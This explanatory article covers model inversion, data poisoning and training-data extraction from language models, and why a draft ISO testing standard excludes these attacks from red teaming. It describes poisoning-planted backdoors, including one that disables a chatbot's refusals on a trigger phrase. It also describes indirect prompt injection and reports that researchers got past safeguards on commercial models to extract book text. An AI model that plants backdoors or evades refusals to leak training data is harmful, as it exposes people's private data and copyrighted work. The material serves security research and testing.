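# Model inversion and data poisoning attacks on machine learning systems, and why prompt-based red teaming does not cover them

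## What are these attacks, and which testing standard leaves them out?

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, which exposes them to two kinds of attack that ordinary software mostly doesn't face. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to infer or reconstruct features of its training data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have studied both for more than a decade, but the proposal for an international standard on testing text-generating AI excludes them by name from its red teaming, the part of testing in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults.

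### The proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8

The document is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, part 8 of a series on testing AI by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). TS stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still too unsettled for a full international standard. It covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems that use generative AI, such as chatbots, summarisers and coding assistants, where a person types text and the system returns text. The proposal's wording comes from *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the page where BSI, Britain's national standards body, invited comments.

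The drafters describe today's methods for assessing such systems as fragmented, and they report that industry, including model developers, increasingly asks for common methods. They want assessments to be reproducible and the results comparable. They have in mind a qualitative specification that would lay out which concerns an assessment has to cover and how to approach them, without technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts.

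Red teaming is one of their main methods, and they define it narrowly as people or models writing prompts to probe a system for vulnerabilities, bias and potential misuse. They distinguish this from the wider penetration testing that cybersecurity teams carry out. They say of their red teaming that "it does not include attack techniques such as model inversion, data poisoning, etc.", which leaves the list of excluded techniques open. The reason they give is that prompting is the primary way governments and industry red-team today. They do not argue that inversion and poisoning are rare or harmless, or that prompts would catch them anyway.

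*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming more broadly, as a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. It does not limit red teaming to prompts.

The drafters do not present red teaming as sufficient. They pair it with benchmarking, in which testers score a system against a target fixed in advance, and they want the standard to describe the limits of each approach. But benchmarking a text system also means feeding inputs to a finished product, so it does not cover the excluded attacks either. BSI's page lists "sensitive data disclosure" among the risks that generative AI makes worse, so the standard is concerned with at least one harm that model inversion can cause, even though its red teaming excludes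 the technique.

Singapore proposed the standard. In a 2026 press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the country's media regulator (IMDA) and enterprise agency (EnterpriseSG) describe it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, focused on benchmarking and red teaming. They do not mention the attacks it excludes.

The project is at an early stage. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards body's copy of the record (ISS, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*), and work started on 12 September 2025, according to the German body's project page (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). The ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI had the project on the agenda of its April 2026 plenary meeting in Singapore. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, when a new project enters the work programme, and in July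 the German page still listed it as an approved work item.

The exclusion appears in the 2025 proposal. ISO notes that a working group has since prepared a draft, but the draft is not public, and the group may have kept, reworded or dropped the exclusion.

### Training, access and security goals

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a program runs examples through it, measures how far the outputs differ from the desired ones (the "loss"), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this across the training data. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, each example has a label, such as "cat" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. A language model needs no labels at first because it learns to predict the next token (a word or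 piece of a word), and the text itself contains the right answer.

Training data shapes a model's parameters, although the finished model does not store that data as readable records. Both attacks exploit this connection. Model inversion uses the model to infer information about its training data, while data poisoning tampers with the training data to change how the model behaves.

Language models usually go through two rounds of training. The first, pretraining, uses a very large general corpus, much of it from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power, which is more text than anyone could read before training starts. The second, post-training, uses a much smaller and more carefully prepared set of material to turn the model into a usable assistant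 or agent. In one common method, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains the model further to give the kind of answer people preferred.

The model is then deployed, or put into use. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish them for anyone to download. Other companies then adapt the model or build products on it, so data collection, training and product development often happen in different organisations. A firm that tests its customer-service chatbot before launch may be unable to see any of the data used to train the underlying model.

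How much an attacker can do depends a good deal on access. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's internal parameters. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and they call the many intermediate cases "gray-box". Some black-box services return only an answer, while others also return probabilities, which can help an attacker infer what was in the training data.

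Security specialists traditionally sort harms by the property that an attack violates. Confidentiality means that information stays with those entitled to it. Integrity means that a system does what its owners intend and has not been tampered with. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. Inversion violates confidentiality. Poisoning mainly violates integrity, though it can also violate availability by making a system too unreliable to use. Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because researchers in this field have used "privacy" for leaks of both training data and the model's design.

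Cryptographic methods can keep a company's data secret during training, but as Vassilev and colleagues point out, they do not stop someone from extracting information about the data by interacting with the trained model.

### The two attacks and their relatives

Suppose an employer trains a face-recognition model on staff photographs to control a door. The model takes in a picture and returns a name with a confidence score. In a model inversion attack, an outsider who has obtained the model and knows that a particular person works there searches for a picture that scores as high as possible for that person's name. If the search goes well, the picture resembles the employee, even though the outsider had no photograph to start from.

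Vassilev and colleagues use "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct "class representatives", meaning typical members of a category. They caution that the results are similar in content to the training images but are not the images themselves. The harm to privacy depends on the category, since a typical member is a recognizable likeness if the category is one employee but only a generic dog if the category is "dog". Other researchers use the term more broadly, for inferring or reconstructing any features of the training data. The ISO proposal does not define the term, so the broader sense is the safer one to assume when judging what the proposal excludes.

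Several neighbouring attacks also target training data, and writers often run them together:

- **Attribute inference** fills in one unknown fact about a person from a model and other known facts about that person. An attacker who knows a patient's age and prescriptions might use a hospital's model to infer a diagnosis.
- **Training-data extraction** gets a generative model to output passages or images that it memorised in training. A language model that completes the start of a sentence with someone's real telephone number has given up training data in this way.
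- **Membership inference** decides whether a given record was in the training data. This sounds milder, but if everyone in the dataset has a rare disease, presence in the dataset is itself a medical fact.

Model extraction does not belong on that list, because the attacker wants the model's parameters or design and may not care about the training data. It can still be a first step towards inversion, since a stolen copy gives a black-box attacker white-box access.

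Spam filters are an everyday target of data poisoning. An email provider retrains its filter on the messages that arrive, so spammers supply part of the training data. If they send enough messages of the right kind, the retrained filter lets later spam through. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers tried this on Gmail around 2016, with millions of emails. In 2008, researchers had shown that poisoning can also make a filter block legitimate mail. They put long runs of words from legitimate mail into spam, and the filter came to associate those words with spam. The Gmail campaign attacked the filter's integrity, while the 2008 experiment attacked availability, because people soon switch off a filter that blocks real mail.

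In each of the real incidents in the NIST taxonomy, the system kept learning from new material after release, and the attackers supplied that material. One was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its release in 2016. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. They also note in the taxonomy that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. The two statements are compatible, but the first is less reassuring for models trained on the open web.

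Poisoning can install a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels. The model labels ordinary pictures correctly but assigns any picture with the square to a category the attacker chose. The model appears to work normally to a tester who never supplies the trigger.

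Two other attacks are easy to confuse with data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to build on, and does not need to touch the training data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a deployed system will read while doing a task for someone. The same page could also be used for data poisoning. If a developer collects it for training, it can alter the model's parameters and affect every later user. Reading the page while answering a question doesn't change an assistant's parameters, so the page has an effect only when it is in the model's input.

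### Where the NIST taxonomy puts them

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the life cycle stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and knows. They do this separately for predictive AI (systems that classify or estimate) and generative AI.

Data poisoning appears in both the predictive and generative halves. It takes place during training and requires control over some of the training data, which the attacker uses to damage integrity or availability. Against generative systems, it can also serve misuse, a fourth goal that Vassilev and colleagues add for attempts to get around a developer's restrictions. For instance, a backdoor might switch off a chatbot's refusals whenever a certain phrase appears. Among attacks on predictive systems, backdoors are unusual because the attacker must influence both the training data, to plant the behaviour,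 and the input at the time of use, to trigger it.

Model inversion appears only in the predictive half, under data reconstruction. This is a privacy attack on a trained model, and the attacker must at least be able to query it. The generative half has no heading for reconstruction. Its nearest equivalent is training-data extraction, which Vassilev and colleagues group with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has restricted) as attacks carried out by direct prompting.

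The ISO proposal, which is about generative text systems, includes prompt-based red teaming but excludes model inversion and data poisoning. A tester who prompts a chatbot into repeating a stranger's email address seems to be doing the kind of red teaming the proposal includes. If so, the exclusion of model inversion applies to methods that go beyond reading the chatbot's replies, such as working from the model's parameters or statistically analysing probabilities collected over many queries. The proposal leaves the exact boundary unclear. Data poisoning is clearly excluded, because the attacker acts on the training data before there is a finished model to prompt.

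| | Prompt attack | Model inversion | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it happens** | While the system is in use | After training, once the attacker can query the model or has a copy of it | Before or during training, including later retraining; the effect shows up in use |
| **What the attacker touches** | The text that goes into the system | The model's outputs and, with white-box access, its parameters; the attacker changes neither | The training data |
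| **What is harmed** | Integrity and the developer's restrictions on misuse; sometimes confidentiality | Confidentiality of the training data | Integrity; sometimes availability |

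## How does model inversion work?

The term "model inversion" comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, in which Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) examined whether someone could infer a patient's genes from a formula for choosing the patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Medical researchers often publish such formulas but keep the underlying records confidential, so this kind of inference could reveal information that confidentiality was meant to protect.

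Strictly speaking, this is attribute inference. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "model inversion" only for attacks that reconstruct typical training inputs, such as faces. The two attacks work in much the same way, but the logic is easier to follow with one gene than with thousands of pixels.

### From a drug dose to a gene

Warfarin prevents clots and strokes, but too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference. An international consortium had pooled patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression, which predicts the dose by multiplying each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Fredrikson and colleagues refitted the regression on 2,644 of these patients and set another 853 aside for comparison.

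The attacker could put any values into the formula and see the predicted dose. The attacker also knew the dose the patient had actually settled on, plus either basic demographics (age, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the genes. From published statistics, the attacker knew how common each value was among the patients and how large the formula's errors tended to be. The settled dose is probably the hardest of these to get, since it is normally kept in a medical file.

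The attacker runs the formula forwards many times. VKORC1 comes in three combinations, so the attacker completes the patient's record with each one in turn and compares the predicted dose with the real one. The closer the two doses are, the more plausible the combination is. The attacker also gives more weight to common combinations than to rare ones, adds up the results over the possible values of any other missing facts, and picks the combination with the highest total.

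Model inversion can only recover information that is reflected in the model's output. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right for 36% of patients, while an attacker using the formula was right for up to 58%. A model trained on the original records specifically to predict this gene did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a model trained to predict that gene was more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, which was right for 75% of patients.

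### The rule behind the guess

The attacker is applying Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(trait given output) = P(output given trait) × P(trait) ÷ P(output)

P(trait) is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the model. P(output given trait) is the likelihood, which the attacker works out by running the model.

Suppose 30% of patients carry a trait, and the model gives a particular output for 60% of carriers and 20% of everyone else. Out of 100 patients, 18 carriers (60% of 30) and 14 others (20% of 70) would get that output. An attacker who sees that output for a patient can estimate the chance that the patient carries the trait as 18 in 32, or about 56%.

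That greatly changes what the attacker believes about one person but improves average accuracy much less. Suppose the model has only one other possible output. Guessing "no trait" for everybody would be right 70 times in 100. Guessing "trait" for the 32 patients with the first output and "no trait" for the other 68 would be right 74 times. If only 10% of patients carried the trait, the same output would raise the chance from 10% to 25%, so "no trait" would remain the best guess for everyone and accuracy would not improve. Fredrikson and colleagues attribute the attack's failure on CYP2C9 to linear models, which predict that gene poorly, but a 75% baseline would also have been hard to beat. On a measure that gives no credit for always naming the most common type, the attack did slightly better than guessing.

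### From a name to a face

Trying every possibility works for a gene with three combinations, but a photograph has far too many possibilities to check. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart replaced the exhaustive check with a search to attack face-recognition models whose input was a picture of about 10,000 pixels.

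The search starts from a blank image and a name. At each step, the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence that the picture shows the named person, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, until the confidence stops rising. Training uses the same kind of calculation to fit the model's parameters to the pictures, but the attack leaves those parameters unchanged.

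The models had learned to recognise 40 people from seven black-and-white photographs each. To test whether the reconstructions were recognisable, the researchers hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction beside five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. In 80% of trials, one of the five photographs showed the target, and that photograph had not been used in training.

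For the simplest of three neural networks, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and they identified up to 87% of targets who were in the line-up. Random guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time. Workers with a good record on the task were right close to 95% of the time. The other two networks produced fainter or blurrier faces, and the workers' scores were lower but still at least twice what guessing would achieve.

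The recovered picture is recognisable, but it isn't one of the seven photographs. In the simplest network, each name has a grid with one weight per pixel, and a name's score depends on how well a picture matches its grid. Each training step adds a little of that person's photographs to the grid and subtracts a little of other people's. A search for the highest score therefore moves towards a blend of all seven photographs that exaggerates whatever distinguishes this person from the other 39. The score doesn't favour any one of the seven, so the attacker can't target a particular photograph.

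Inversion can produce images that are no closer to the originals than a plain average of the images in the class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an inversion attack on the message produced by an audit of training labels, rather than on the model directly. Across 11 settings, the recovered images scored 12.4 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the originals, where higher is closer, compared with 12.6 for the class average.

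### Public images as a guide

Searching pixel by pixel works badly on deeper networks because many images get high scores without showing anything recognizable. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the 2015 method to make images that resemble random noise but still get confidence above 90% for the chosen class.

In *The Secret Revealer* (2019), Zhang and colleagues limited the search to images that look like faces by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to tell generated images from real ones. Once the discriminator often fails, the generator can turn almost any list of numbers into a plausible face. Zhang and colleagues trained their GAN on public images, so the attacker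 needs no private photographs. They then looked for the list of numbers whose face got the highest score for the target's name from the model under attack.

*Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) interprets inversion probabilistically, which makes the link to the warfarin attack easier to see. The generator is the prior, making some pictures likely and others practically impossible, and the target model supplies the likelihood. Wang and colleagues look for a range of pictures that fit a class instead of a single best one, and they tested this on chest X-rays as well as faces.

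Zhang and colleagues report that their attack improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work on a state-of-the-art face classifier. They also prove that more predictive models are more vulnerable to inversion, because the attacker exploits the same strong link between features and labels that makes a model predictive. The 2015 experiment seems to conflict with this, since the network that made the most mistakes gave the clearest faces. But what an attack recovers also depends on how well the attack suits the network.

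Chen, Kahla and colleagues make a similar argument in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021). They report that earlier attacks on a leading face classifier reached an identification rate of at most 45%, and they attribute this to weaknesses in the attacks rather than to such networks retaining little about private data. Their attack first runs the public images through the target model and uses the labels it assigns to train the GAN, so the generator learns which features this particular model responds to.

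### Parameters, scores or labels

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate exactly how each change to a picture would affect the score. Many image networks also store, among their parameters, the average and spread of the signals that training images produced in each layer. An attack called DeepInversion searches for pictures that reproduce these statistics. When Wen and colleagues trained a model without updating the statistics, DeepInversion's results were clearly worse.

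An attacker who sees only confidence scores can estimate the same information by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the score changes. In the 2015 study, this took about a minute on the simplest network, and the faces looked identical to those from the white-box attack. For the other two networks, Fredrikson and colleagues calculated that one reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days, because each step needed about 20,000 queries. They also found that rounding the scores coarsely stopped the attack.

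An attacker can work faster by training a second network to turn the model's scores back into pictures, or by querying the model to build a copy and then attacking the copy. Wen and colleagues tried attacking a copy and found that the stronger attacks still worked better with the real model's parameters, especially on complicated images. However, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) note in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* that black-box attacks using GANs can beat comparable white-box ones. A good prior can partly make up for limited access to the model.

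Model inversion can work even when the model returns only a label, without a score. The attacker makes small changes to the current picture and notes which ones change the label. The pattern shows roughly where the boundary of the class lies, and the attacker moves the picture away from it, into the region where the model consistently returns the target's name. When Jin and colleagues ran a published attack of this kind on an undefended face classifier, it succeeded 73% of the time.

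### A person's record or a general pattern?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, has objected that attacks like the one on warfarin may reveal nothing about anybody's record. The link between VKORC1 and warfarin dose is a fact of human biology, so a formula fitted to other patients would contain it too. An attacker could use that formula to make nearly the same guess about someone whose record nobody collected, and would then have learned something about that person that did not come from their data.

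Jayaraman and Evans ask much the same question in the title of *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022). Imputation is the statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the values that are present. An attacker with a good sample of similar patients could impute the gene without using the model. If this works as well as the attack, the model has leaked nothing beyond what the sample already contained.

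The warfarin results mostly support the objection. The purpose-built model, which learned to predict the gene directly from patient records, was a little more accurate than inversion, so anyone with comparable records would not have needed the formula. The 853 patients left out when the formula was fitted allow a more direct check. Fredrikson and colleagues predicted VKORC1 about three points more accurately for patients in the training data than for those left out, and the difference persisted on average over 100 other splits of the data. But it is small compared with the 22 points by which the attack beat guessing, so removing a patient's record before training would have reduced the attacker's advantage only a little.

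Attribute inference can sometimes expose individual records. The 2015 study also attacked models built from lifestyle surveys. These models were decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions. The sensitive survey answers included whether a person had cheated on a partner or watched pornography. The 2014 method did poorly on these models. In one survey, it would have wrongly labeled a person as having watched pornography in the past year almost 60% of the time.

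The company hosting the trees also published how many survey respondents had followed each path through them. With those counts, the attack produced no false positives for people who had taken part in the surveys, but its precision was significantly worse for people who hadn't. This is a real leak of training data by McSherry's standard. It could happen when only one or two respondents followed a path, because the count for that path would nearly reveal their answer.

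The objection is much weaker for face recognition. The relationship between a gene and a dose is shared by thousands of patients, but a category in a face-recognition model may represent a single employee. In that case, removing the employee's photographs from the training data would remove the pattern altogether.

### How much of a realistic face comes from the model?

In GAN-based attacks, the generator produces a convincing face whatever the target model contributes, so a realistic image is not evidence of a leak. Evaluators need to check whether the face matches the person the attack targeted.

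Most studies have used an automatic test to check whether a reconstruction resembles the target. They train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count the reconstruction as a success if that classifier labels it with the target's name. Recent attacks often pass this test more than 90% of the time. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the test is unsound. The attacker searches for an image that the first classifier labels with the target's name, and sometimes finds one that doesn't resemble the person. A second classifier trained on the same photographs for the same task tends to have the same weakness, so it mislabels the image too.

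They tested this by running reconstructions that did not look like their targets through second classifiers, which accepted between 74% and 98% of them as the target. For comparison, they paired ordinary photographs of strangers with names at random, and the classifiers accepted fewer than 1% of those pairings.

Ho and colleagues then used a different judge, Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.0, which had not been trained on the private task. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. In a test on real photographs from one collection, Gemini accepted 94% of genuine matches and 4% of mismatches. Across 27 combinations of attack, model and public images, no attack reached a success rate of 80% with Gemini as the judge, and one attack's rate fell from 91% under the earlier judge to 28%. This criticism doesn't apply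 to the 2015 line-ups, which people judged, although those involved only 40 faces and much simpler networks.

The choice of public images made a large difference. The table shows four of Ho and colleagues' results, from two published attacks. Within each pair of rows, the attack and the model are the same, and only the public images used to train the generator differ. CelebA and FaceScrub are collections of celebrity photographs, FFHQ contains portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

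| Attack | Private photographs | Public images | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90% | 80% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | FFHQ | 78% | 45% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 73% | 2% |

The attack practically failed when it used faces from artworks as the prior, yet it still scored 73% on the second classifier. Much of the attacker's success therefore depends on having public images close to the private ones. The effect was milder in an earlier test. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), a research digest, the attack by Zhang and colleagues still beat its predecessors when its public photographs came from a different collection.

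But the prior can't explain all of the likeness. In the test on FaceScrub photographs, Gemini matched a random stranger to the target only about 4% of the time. When the attack used Flickr portraits against the FaceScrub model, Gemini matched its images to the target 34% of the time. The portraits contained no information about which face belonged to which name, so the extra likeness must have come from the FaceScrub model.

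For further evidence, Wen and colleagues put a black square in the corner of some training images, so that the model learned it strongly, and then checked which attacks reproduced it. DeepInversion reproduced the square without using any outside images, and the attack by Zhang and colleagues also reproduced it. An older black-box attack never did, even when given marked images as its auxiliary data, so its output apparently depended little on what the model had learned. However, the square was much easier to recover than one person's photograph would be, because it appeared in many images and always looked the same.

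Current attacks are weakest at recovering particular photographs. Wen and colleagues define a full reconstruction as a set of the same size as the training set, and do not let the attacker use the private data to choose the best results. Without those conditions, an attacker could generate every possible picture and claim success. None of the ten attacks they compared came close to an exact reconstruction.

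With more training data, the reconstructions produced by the attack by Zhang and colleagues became better as a collection of faces but worse as copies of particular photographs. As the training set grew from 1,000 photographs to 20,000, the reconstructions scored better on a common measure of how closely two collections of images resemble each other overall. Wen and colleagues also showed OpenAI's GPT-4o a real training photograph with six reconstructions, one for each training set size, and asked which was most similar. GPT-4o chose the one from the smallest set 34% of the time and the one from the largest 5% of the time, where chance would give 17%. Researchers who report only the overall resemblance score could easily mistake its improvement for a growing leak.

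### Working back from the parameters alone

One line of research tries to recover individual training examples. It started from a mathematical result that, when certain simple networks are trained for long enough, their parameters approach a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples nearest the boundary between two classes. Haim and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker who has the parameters can search for a set of examples whose contributions add up to them, and that this sometimes recovers real training images.

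*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that the sum alone doesn't identify the examples. Under certain conditions, an attacker can replace one example with two others on opposite sides of it, or merge two into a point between them, and the sum still matches the parameters. If the training data leaves some direction of the input space unused, infinitely many false training sets fit the parameters perfectly, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. The attacker can't tell these sets from the real one without outside knowledge.

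In practice that knowledge can be as basic as the range of pixel values, which Haim and colleagues used. Refael and colleagues took this away by adding a constant to every pixel before training and not telling the attacker. With a small shift, the reconstructions only vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a large one they failed entirely. The theory also implies that longer training makes this attack harder, because a network closer to the mathematical ideal leaves more room for false solutions.

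These proofs cover two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes, and they do not apply to the GAN-based attacks, which use a strong prior of their own. The owner of an ordinary image model can also take only limited reassurance from them, because the normal range of pixel values is well known. Refael and colleagues suggest keeping a shift secret as a possible defence, but leave open whether an attacker could work out the shift from the model itself.

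## What can be recovered from a language model?

Attacks on image classifiers mostly recover a likeness of the training data, but a language model can reproduce parts of its training text word for word. It is trained to predict exactly what comes next in a text, and if it learns to do this almost perfectly for one passage, it can output that passage.

### Why a model recites some passages

Each pretraining step raises the probability that the model gives to the token that came next in the training text. Most sentences appear only once or a few times, and their effects blend into general patterns of grammar and fact. When the same passage appears hundreds of times, training repeatedly raises the probabilities of the same tokens, and the model can end up giving each one a probability close to 1. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised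 a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model.

The model has to be nearly certain because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If every token has a probability of 90%, the model will produce an exact 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts and an exact 100-token passage fewer than three times in 100,000. Ordinary prose allows several reasonable continuations at most points, so the probability of reproducing it exactly falls much faster. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the example of one of Meta's early Llama models, which produced the exact next 50 tokens of a quotation from *The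 Great Gatsby* 35% of the time when given the start of it.

Language models can be much more likely to reproduce passages that are repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) prompted Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, with the beginnings of 1,000 passages from its training data. Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.9% of attempts for passages that occurred once in that data and 48.5% for passages that occurred at least ten times, although only 26 passages were in the second group. The rates for another open model, OLMo 3, were 0.2% and 2.8%, so the number of copies doesn't determine the risk by itself. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research on multilingual models in which, among similar languages, those with less training text tended to show more memorisation.

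In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that memorisation rises steadily with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the text the model sees first. Larger models have more room to store specific passages as well as general patterns. A longer opening helps because many documents may share the same first five words, but a whole paragraph usually belongs to only one. Attackers can therefore extract more when they already know more, as Vassilev and colleagues note. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model with six billion parameters correctly continued 33% of passages after seeing 50 tokens and 65% after seeing 450.

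Developers may not be able to avoid memorisation altogether. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, for some learning problems, a model has to memorise training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy.

### How long a match has to be

A model can also produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, if the sentence is predictable. Researchers therefore usually require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, before they count the output as extraction.

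Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested how the length of the continuation affects measured extraction. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate the continuation. With a 10-token continuation, it matched 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was text the model could predict without having trained on it. With 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 later ones, and that passage contained text that was probably in the training data.

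### From GPT-2 to whole books

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and used membership inference to pick out 1,800 samples that looked memorised. They searched for these on the web, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. The checks confirmed that 604 were memorised, including some that contained people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

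In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200 (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared the output with a very large collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

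These early studies sampled passages from across the training data, so they could estimate how much a model memorised on average but not how much of a particular book it contained. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 models with published weights. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. White-box access let them get this probability directly, without generating text. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least one in 1,000.

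Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. When the researchers prompted it with the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated an almost perfect copy of the whole text.

A language model can memorise much more text than anyone could extract by prompting it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors, and counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in the later book. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At 1,000 attempts per second, the model would need several times the age of the universe to produce some of the other memorised passages.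 One pair of books showed practically no memorisation, so the test doesn't find it everywhere.

### Commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and often filter the output as well. Between August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models through the companies' paid interfaces, where they could see only the replies. They counted a passage only if at least 100 words matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. These were their best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

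| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Had to defeat safeguards first? | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. They also chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most attempts still recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes for *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and plot, but no passage matched the book's text closely enough to count as recovered. All four companies have since released newer models.

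Researchers disagree about how much more text can be recovered from a commercial model after fine-tuning. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three models, mostly on novels, and tested them on 81 books not used in the fine-tuning. They report recovering up to 85–90% of a book in pieces, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

Cooper (2026), who worked on several of the book studies above, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the headline percentage is invalid because it counts any run of five matching words. The models also received summaries of the test passages, so they could have rebuilt short phrases from words in the summaries. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead, the same measure still gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*,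 although they describe that condition as yielding very little extraction.

In a version of their paper, Liu and colleagues break down the matches by length, and the results support much of this criticism. In their tests on authors left out of the extra training, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and fewer than 6% were in runs of 50 or more. The matches covered about half of an average book, so only around 3% of the text was in long runs. Some results were far above this average, though. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction.

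Liu and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words verbatim. Post-training suppressed most of this recitation, but further training on Haruki Murakami's novels restored much of it, even for books by other authors. The post-trained model had evidently kept the text in its parameters, though it rarely produced it.

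### Text from stored embeddings

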